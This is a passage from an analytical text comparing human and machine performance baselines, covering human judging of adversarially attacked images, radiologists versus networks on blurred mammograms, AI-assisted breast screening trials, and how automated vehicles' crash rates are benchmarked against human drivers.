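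That left 2,629 images the network got wrong, presumably including the 632 photographs it got wrong even before the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each chose one of the ten classes for every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

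For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. In these images, the attack had turned one object into a fairly clear picture of another, such as a horse into a dog. Many of the other invalid images showed no clear object.

### The 90.46% estimate

On average, the three people chose the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 63.7%. To estimate how people would do on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues added the 7,371 images that the network had got right:

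(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The calculation assumes that the participants would have made no mistakes on those 7,371 images, which they had not seen. The estimate would be 89.0% if they had missed 2% of them and 86.8% if they had missed 5%. Most of these images are probably easy to recognise, since the attack failed to fool the network with them, but people are unlikely to identify thousands of tiny photographs without a mistake.

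The attack targeted the network and not the people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, so the human estimate of 90.46% is not a robustness score that can be compared directly with the network's 73.71%. GPT-4 is a better comparison because the attack did not target it either. It chose the original label for 44.1% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.3% on the whole test under the same assumption. People are about 5 points ahead of GPT-4, compared with 17 points ahead of the network. GPT-4's higher score does not show that it is more robust than the network, because an attack designed against GPT-4 could lower its score much further.

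Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that, with larger networks and more training data, the score would level off at about 90%. They take the match with the human estimate as support for both figures. The match could easily be a coincidence, though, since one figure is for networks under direct attack and the other is for people looking at images made to fool a network.

### Four judges

Three people are too few to represent human vision, and these three belonged to the team that built the network. They knew the ten classes well and knew the images had been attacked, which may have made them better at recognising the altered images than an ordinary viewer. This knowledge may also have made them doubt pictures they would otherwise have recognised. They worked at home or in the office over several days, with no control over screen size or viewing distance.

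An image was valid if it received two correct answers, and GPT-4's could be one of them, even though GPT-4 was right less often than the people. A model's answer is useful for finding images to recheck, but it can't establish what people see in them.

The validity rule also accepts some ambiguous images. Suppose a picture looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each judge picks one at random. At least two of the four will pick "horse" 69% of the time, which makes the picture valid if that was the original label. Other images may count as invalid for the wrong reason, because the rule did not require that the judges could recognise the photograph before the attack. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also missed more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable from the start.

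Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%, or 7,371 out of 9,273. The estimate for people rises to 96.46%, but some of that increase is circular, because the same people's mistakes determined which images to remove. One group should screen the images and another should provide the human score. Both groups should also see the original photographs, at a separate time, so that researchers can tell what the attack changed.

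The screening would have to be repeated for every network, since each attack produces its own set of images. It may also matter more as networks improve, because the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that changes designed against an adversarially trained network are more likely to alter what people see. A larger share of a better network's errors may therefore be on invalid images. Swin-L, the most robust of the four networks Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures, correctly classified 79.7% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and 62.3% after an attack with an ε of 4. If some of the images behind that 17-point drop no longer match their labels, the drop overstates how often the network fails on objects people can still recognise.

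## Mammograms read by radiologists and by networks

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer do the tested task professionally, unlike the ImageNet labellers, who trained for a single test. Radiologists examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide which women to call back for further tests. Missing a cancer may delay treatment, and a false alarm may lead to a biopsy for a healthy woman. Researchers can test radiologists on altered images, as with any other observer, but can also follow the women they screen and count the cancers that screening missed.

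### Blurring mammograms by a known amount

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks and radiologists find cancer from the same features. They removed fine detail from mammograms and checked whose answers changed.

They did this with a low-pass filter, a kind of blur. A program treats the image as a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some narrow. It weakens the narrow waves, which carry the fine detail, and adds everything up again. Each wave keeps a share M of its strength:

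M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

Here D is the number of waves per millimetre of breast, and D₀ is the cutoff that sets how strong the filter is. With a cutoff of one wave per millimetre, a pattern that repeats every 2 mm keeps 88% of its strength, one that repeats every millimetre keeps 61%, and one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 14%.

Makino and colleagues used the unaltered images and eight filters, with cutoff wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm. Radiologists in earlier work could see simulated motion blur of 0.4 mm or more, so the three mildest filters may have been too weak to notice. Real mammograms also blur when patients move, but Makino and colleagues chose this type of filter mainly because they could say exactly what it removed. Images from another hospital would be a more realistic test, but might differ in many unknown ways.

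Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, which included at least two views of each breast, and decided whether each breast had cancer. They saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen filter strength, because remembering an earlier version could have influenced their answers. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer and 356 had a benign finding. The other 1,022 had not had a biopsy.

The networks read every exam at all nine strengths. Makino and colleagues trained five copies each of two network designs. One design zooms in on suspicious areas, as radiologists do, and the other looks at several views together. The main results were the same for both.

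### Separating the filter's effect from everything else

Because each radiologist saw only one version of each exam, raw scores could mislead. A cautious radiologist might have seen a difficult cancer with heavy blur while a bolder one saw it sharp. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which the probability that a reader calls a breast malignant is

p = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the particular breast, and ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term γ is the effect of the filter and has a separate value for each combination of filter strength and lesion type. If the other three terms add up to 0.5, the reader calls the breast malignant 62% of the time without a filter. A γ of −1 lowers this to 38%.

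A negative γ means that readers became less inclined to report cancer, whether or not it was there. To see whether they also became worse at telling cancers from other cases, the researchers used the model to simulate the missing answers and measured the distance between the answers for cancers and those for other cases. For yes-or-no answers, this distance is the share of cancers called malignant minus the share of other breasts called malignant.

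Makino and colleagues compared each group only with its own results on unfiltered images. They considered the conditions too different to say whether radiologists or networks were better overall.

### Why one average would hide the difference

Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. A low-pass filter makes them much harder to see. Soft-tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue, are mostly larger. The filter blurs their edges, but their overall shape can remain.

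Combining results for microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions can make radiologists and networks look equally robust when they are not. Suppose a filter lowers radiologists' detection of microcalcifications by 40 points and doesn't affect their detection of soft-tissue lesions, while it lowers the networks' detection of both by 20. If the two types are equally common, both groups lose 20 points on average. When Makino and colleagues pooled their actual data, radiologists and networks also appeared about equally robust.

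When the lesion types were analyzed separately, filtering made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications. Radiologists got steadily worse under the milder filters, which didn't affect the networks, but the networks did get worse under the strongest filters. For soft-tissue lesions, filtering made the networks worse and had almost no effect on radiologists.

The finding that filtering had almost no effect on radiologists' detection of soft-tissue lesions comes from only 30 malignant lesions. Radiologists gave about 33 answers on these at each filter strength. If they detect 70% of such cancers, the difference between two strengths has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. A large loss is unlikely, because the results were flat across eight filters and a similar number of microcalcifications was enough to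 show an effect.

### What the networks used

Makino and colleagues also trained new copies of the networks on filtered images, to check whether the originals had failed only because blur was unfamiliar. These copies separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary for identifying these lesions, although the original networks relied on it. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly, which suggests that the filter had removed information the networks needed.

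Makino and colleagues then tested where in the image the networks found this detail. Seven radiologists read 120 unfiltered exams and drew up to three boxes per view around the areas they found most suspicious. When the researchers filtered only the area outside the boxes, the networks' performance on soft-tissue lesions fell about as much as when they filtered the whole image. It fell less when they filtered only the area inside the boxes. The networks were apparently using fine detail scattered across parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked.

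But the boxes were small, so filtering the outside altered far more of the image than filtering the inside. The networks in this test had also trained only on sharp images. Some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar look of a mostly blurred image rather than from the loss of signs of cancer.

### A fragile shortcut or a signal that people miss

One explanation is that the networks learned a shortcut that may not work elsewhere. Makino and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma. Fine detail in a mammogram is a plausible source of such shortcuts because it depends partly on the machine, its settings and the image processing. Networks retrained without this detail did as well, which fits the explanation.

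The other explanation is that the scattered detail carries real evidence of cancer. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports that radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell abnormal from normal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. Researchers call this first impression the "gist" of the image and measure it with d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing.

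*Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023) reports that removing fine detail in the 2016 work lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26. For an unbiased observer, that is a drop from about 70% hits and 30% false alarms to 55% and 45%. Removing coarse detail instead left d′ at 0.96. So radiologists seem to use fine detail spread across the breast when they only glimpse a mammogram. With time to search, they can find the lesion itself, which may be why blur hardly affected them in the New York study.

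Radiologists can weakly sense signs of cancer in mammograms taken up to three years before it became visible. If they rate one such mammogram and one from a woman who stayed healthy, they rate the first higher 54 to 60% of the time. Raat and Evans found that removing the coarsest detail and brightening the image improved these ratings. This finding needs repeating on new images, because the improvement appeared at two of the four filter strengths but not at the one between them, and everyone saw the same 20 early mammograms.

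If Makino's networks were using this gist signal, a similar network should detect it too. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* tested such a network from the same New York group and found that it had difficulty distinguishing mammograms with only a gist signal from normal ones. This is evidence against the second explanation, though a weak signal would be hard for any observer to detect.

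Evidence from another AI system, Transpara, suggests that networks can find something real in mammograms that radiologists have passed as normal. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies of interval cancers, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. Transpara had put 45% of the preceding mammograms in its highest-risk group, which is meant to hold about a tenth of all exams. Radiologists had overlooked some of these cancers, since 20 to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier image. Even if Transpara flagged all of those, it would still have flagged roughly 20 to 30% of the rest, more than the tenth expected by chance. However, it may have been responding to signs of general risk rather than to a cancer already present.

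Both explanations could be true, because a pattern can be real evidence of cancer and still disappear when a hospital changes its scanner. Testing the New York networks on mammograms from other scanners would show whether the pattern carries over. Adding the networks' scores to radiologists' decisions would show whether it helps find more cancers.

### Radiologists in a study and at work

In a reader study, radiologists read a prepared set of cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how well the results of such studies match normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, where one of 14 participating radiologists read each case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

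| | Routine screening | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in screening. People who seldom find a target become less willing to report one and may stop searching sooner. The figures in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for a change in willingness to report cancer than for a change in the ability to see it.

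A network that found 80% of these cancers with the same false-alarm rate would have looked worse than radiologists did in the laboratory but better than the same hospital's radiologists did at work. Cancer was also much more common in Makino's exams than in the hospital's normal screening (up to 8.6% of women, compared with about 0.3%). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes much of this problem, but a radiologist who expects few cancers might give up sooner on a blurred one.

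Another difference is that clinics often have a woman's earlier mammograms for comparison, whereas Makino's radiologists saw a single picture that combined the images from one exam. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025) reports that previous studies mostly found that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists find. A reader study without earlier mammograms may therefore understate radiologists' accuracy on healthy women.

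The laboratory also differed from the clinic in time and consequences. The laboratory session allowed just under two minutes per case and ended after 100 cases, while a screening radiologist may read more than 5,000 exams a year. No patient's treatment depended on the laboratory answers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should therefore have been more careful in the clinic, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the cancers missed there.

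### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial avoided these problems by testing AI in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every exam, or screening with the AI system Transpara.

In the other group, Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam that scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists first read the images unaided and then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas. Radiologists always made the final decision. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's exams to read.

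*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
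| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9 to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of that range was below this limit. The trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

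The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade early lesions did not increase, so there is reason to expect some benefit from finding the extra cancers sooner.

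MASAI could establish that radiologists using a particular network found more cancers in real patients without more false alarms, which the New York experiment could not. The network doesn't have to rely on the same features as a radiologist to help in this way, and one that relies on different features may even be more useful as a second reader.

The trial did not measure how well the network would do alone. Transpara gave 3,800 women its top score, but radiologists called back only 1,110 women in the whole AI group, including some with low scores. Even among the roughly 1% of exams with the highest risk, they called back 38.9%. The human baseline was two radiologists working normally. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each exam knowing the network's scores and marks. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores.

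A scattered signal of the kind Makino and colleagues describe would be hard to use in this arrangement, because it gives a radiologist no particular spot to examine. An additional MRI scan might help. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI identified high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. In this group, women who had an additional MRI had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. This is evidence that MRI helps the women AI selects, but it doesn't show which features of the mammogram the AI used.

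### New scanners and poor images

MASAI used one model of scanner and one version of Transpara, so it did not test what happens when either changes. Even in this setting, Transpara put only 7.2% of exams in the highest-risk group, when its settings should have put about 10% there. A larger discrepancy at another hospital could send too many exams to two radiologists, or result in more women with cancer having their exams read by only one.

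Results vary between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled studies of AI systems reading alone. On average, a system scored a mammogram with cancer higher than one without 89% of the time, but the expected range for a new setting was 73 to 96%. The review therefore recommends that each screening programme test a system on the programme's own images before using it.

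The trial also provides little evidence about degraded images, because clinics replace them. Radiologists asked for new images when the quality or positioning was inadequate, which happened for 96 women, about 0.1% of the total. When software failures kept Transpara from analysing 342 exams, radiologists read them in the usual way. These safeguards help make the system safe in use, and laboratory comparisons normally leave them out. They don't protect against blur that changes the network's score but is too slight for anyone to notice. Researchers could test for this by applying Makino's filters to the stored trial images and counting how many of the 338 cancers drop out of the top risk group.

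A much larger trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting in England and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it has 30 sites, so it may include a wider range of equipment than the Swedish trial. But if its clinics also retake poor images, it will contain few of the blurred mammograms on which the New York networks and radiologists differed.

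## Human drivers as the standard for automated vehicles

A car has to cope with whatever fog it drives into, whereas a clinic can retake a blurred mammogram. Lawmakers have also made the human baseline for driving a formal standard in legislation and vehicle regulations, and researchers compare automated vehicles with human crash rates calculated from police records. The law refers to a careful and competent driver, while the police records cover all drivers, including people who were drunk or looking at a phone.

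### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without automated vehicles. This part of the Act is not yet in force. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

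The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from June to 9 September. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", though the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one would go beyond the planned international rules and delay the safety benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. The industry body ITS UK supports the new draft.

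The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and driving only within the system's design limits. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to show whether they meet such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are on the road, which is too late for the authorisation decision. The department assumes instead that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them. This is less certain for a machine than for a person, because a machine can pass every test an examiner thinks of and still miss something that no careful person would miss.

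One principle requires that, if a company compares its vehicle with people, the human data come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. An ordinary average crash rate wouldn't qualify. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the human baseline as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which would be easier to test.

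### A driver model with reaction times

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car within its lane. It requires them to avoid crashes that a competent and careful driver could avoid. Its guidance includes a simple model of such a driver, which engineers can run in a simulation. When another car cuts in, the model driver reacts in four steps:

1. The driver notices a risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
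2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes come on.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the driver is closing on the other car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before braking begins, and by about 21 m before the two cars are moving at the same speed. The crash was therefore preventable if the gap was 25 m when the driver noticed the risk, but with a gap of 15 m the model driver would have crashed too.

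The regulation also sets a direct test for cut-ins. According to its text on Lexploria, a legal database, the test applies if the other car keeps to its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed for steady braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the reaction. At 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 m. Adding the 0.72 seconds of visible movement to the 0.35 gives 1.07 seconds, close to the 1.15 that the model driver takes before braking.

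The model driver reacts slowly but never overlooks a car, even in fog, so it is a baseline for reaction time but not for robustness. It does nothing until it detects a danger and then brakes fully, whereas a defensive driver would ease off earlier. A second model in the regulation brakes more gradually, but neither closely matches real drivers. In simulations of 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car cut in, one of the two models generally braked later than the drivers had. A system that only matches that model could perform worse than those drivers.

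A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Its safety standard is "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but only as a general concept. Under the proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define this driver, and no single approach would be preferred. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with different human baselines.

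### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of this driving with human crash rates. They sorted the crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

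Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. People driving that distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo had about 180, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures were about 58 and 3. All of these count crashes regardless of who caused them. The main types of injury crash were:

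| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

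Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles from several companies struck another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often. A better vision system can prevent only some of the crashes in which another car hits the vehicle from behind.

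### How researchers build the human benchmark

Police records and robotaxi records cover different crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until 2025 this included very minor contacts. Human drivers, by contrast, leave many crashes unreported. Waymo's researchers therefore start with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, exclude motorway crashes, and make two adjustments.

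They first adjust for location, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. If rᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

B = Σ wᵢrᵢ

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre. They do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 3. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the right benchmark for them is 5, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 3 would match the human average but be 40% below the adjusted benchmark.

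The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers divide the reported number by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected human rate and would be 74% below it without the correction. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

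The human and automated crash rates also have to use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. If the first were used, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash more than 70% more often.

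### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the robotaxi data instead of adding unreported crashes to the human data. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the vehicle's sensors. They judged 22% to be definitely or possibly reportable, including 64 crashes involving Waymo vehicles driving with no one at the wheel.

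On that basis, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% below the human rate, which would have produced about 200 such crashes. If Teoh and colleagues had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still have been 36% lower. The companies write the accounts, so some omissions are likely. Jang had a language model make a similar judgement, and it classified 46% of the crashes in which a company had named a police agency as unreportable because the written account never mentioned the police.

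The two methods' results differ most for Austin and San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show reductions of 84% in Austin and 90% in San Francisco, the largest of any city. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is close to its rate in Phoenix, but the human benchmark it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower IIHS figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. IIHS also used human crash rates for whole urban areas and did not adjust for where Waymo drove. If Waymo drove mostly in the dense centre, that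 would make its record look worse than it was.

These results apply only to Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that companies' safety claims have no common yardstick. Crash counts alone can't provide one, since they rise with miles driven, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

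### Empty cars, average drivers and deaths

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be injured. Jang found that the robotaxi was empty in 52% of robotaxi crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving robotaxis and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not a passenger is present. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common than in the human benchmark. Empty cars therefore probably account for some, but not most, of the reduction in injuries.

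The choice of human driver is a more basic problem. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers. Waymo also compares its system in simulations with a model driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict", but it has no crash rate for such people because nobody records how many miles they drive. Suppose, as an invented example, that impaired and distracted driving makes up 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. The remaining 90% of miles would produce 60% of crashes, a rate one third below average. An 82% reduction against all drivers would then be a 73% reduction against the careful ones, which is still large, but a system only 20% better than average would be worse than a careful driver. The published crash rates therefore show whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but they don't directly settle the question in the British Act.

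Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. If nobody dies in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate takes about 250 million miles with no deaths, or about 395 million with one death. Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, but the national rate includes rural roads and motorways, and Waymo itself says that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. Its 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is good evidence of a benefit, though deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion.

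### From missed objects to harm

Crash rates measure harm directly, as the Swedish screening trial did by counting cancers, but only after vehicles are in use. Perception tests can come first. To estimate risk from them, an engineer needs to know how common each condition is and how often a miss leads to harm:

R = Σ f × m × h

The sum runs over driving conditions, such as clear weather and fog. For each condition, f is its share of all encounters with something the driver must notice, m is the chance of missing it, and h is the chance that a miss causes harm. A perception test measures only m.

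The figures in this example are invented:

| Share of pedestrians missed | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| In clear weather | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| In fog | 5% | 10% |
| Overall, with fog 1% of the time | 0.149% | 0.120% |
| Overall, with fog 3% of the time | 0.247% | 0.319% |

If 1% of encounters happen in fog, the person's overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.149%. The model misses fewer pedestrians than the person under those conditions, but more where 3% of encounters happen in fog, even though their miss rates in clear weather and in fog stay the same. Their overall rates are equal when fog makes up about 1.6% of encounters. A test with equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures would show the model missing 5.01% of pedestrians and the person 2.55%, which would wrongly suggest that the person does better where only 1% of encounters happen in fog.

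The chance that a miss causes harm can also change the result. If that chance is 1% in clear weather and 2% in fog, perhaps because the driver has less time to recover, and there is fog 1% of the time, the model causes 22.0 injuries per million encounters and the person 19.9, even though the model misses fewer pedestrians. The chance of harm may also differ between the person and the model. A person who slows down in fog has a better chance of stopping after noticing a pedestrian late, and so does a vehicle programmed to slow down.

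A car's cameras record many pictures of the same pedestrian, so the miss rate for a single picture can differ from the miss rate for a drive. If a model misses 10% of pictures and its errors are independent, it misses five in a row 0.001% of the time. If the same patch of fog causes all five errors, the chance of missing all five could stay near 10%. Engineers therefore need video of complete encounters to estimate m.

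This model would fail the rule that a system should see what people can see because of its fog result, however rare fog is. It would pass under the risk formula in the clearer place, provided that misses in fog were not much more harmful than other misses. A vehicle that refuses to drive in fog would also do better under the formula. Such refusal is one purpose of the British principle about design limits, and it requires the vehicle to recognise when it can no longer see well enough.

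NHTSA opened an investigation into this ability in October 2024, after four Teslas using the company's Full Self-Driving system crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA examined whether the system, in about 2.4 million vehicles, could detect reduced visibility and respond properly. Without a mileage figure for those conditions, four crashes don't show how the system compares with human drivers. Full Self-Driving also requires human supervision, so the relevant comparison is between a person driving and a person supervising the system.

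An automated vehicle can have a good overall crash rate and still drive poorly in one condition. Waymo's main cities get no appreciable snow, so its record there is little evidence of how its vehicles handle snow. The human mileage data it uses are annual averages, which can't separate day from night. Teoh and colleagues' human mileage data had the same limitation. Before a company expands into a city with more fog or snow, perception tests in those conditions may be the best evidence available.

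### Failures shared by a whole fleet

Human drivers usually make mistakes independently of one another, but a thousand robotaxis may run the same software and share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on a given night, so the expected number of crashes is one. If the crashes are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one software fault that the night's weather may trigger, the chance that every vehicle crashes is one in a thousand. Real fleets fall between these extremes because their vehicles are in different places and meet different traffic. Human drivers aren't fully independent either, since a sudden fog can affect many of them at once.

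The risk formula gives the same average for one crash every night as for a thousand crashes on one night in every thousand, but hospitals can handle the first more easily. A regulator who cares about disasters therefore needs to know more than R. Waymo's vehicles can ask a person for information in unusual situations, but remote help may also run short if a condition confuses the whole fleet and produces many requests at once.

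Shared software also limits what past mileage can show. The error bars on Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes occur independently, and they can't account for a fault that no situation has yet triggered or one that the next update introduces. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It says that researchers usually group versions when studying safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too little data for each release. It evaluates new releases separately before using them. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but a new release has no driverless miles of its own.

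Doubts about the software can likewise stop a whole fleet. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes. But a repair can also reach every vehicle at once, whereas what one driver learns from a near-crash does little for other drivers. The danger of a shared fault depends partly on how quickly the company can find it and ground or update the vehicles.

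### Sensors without a human counterpart

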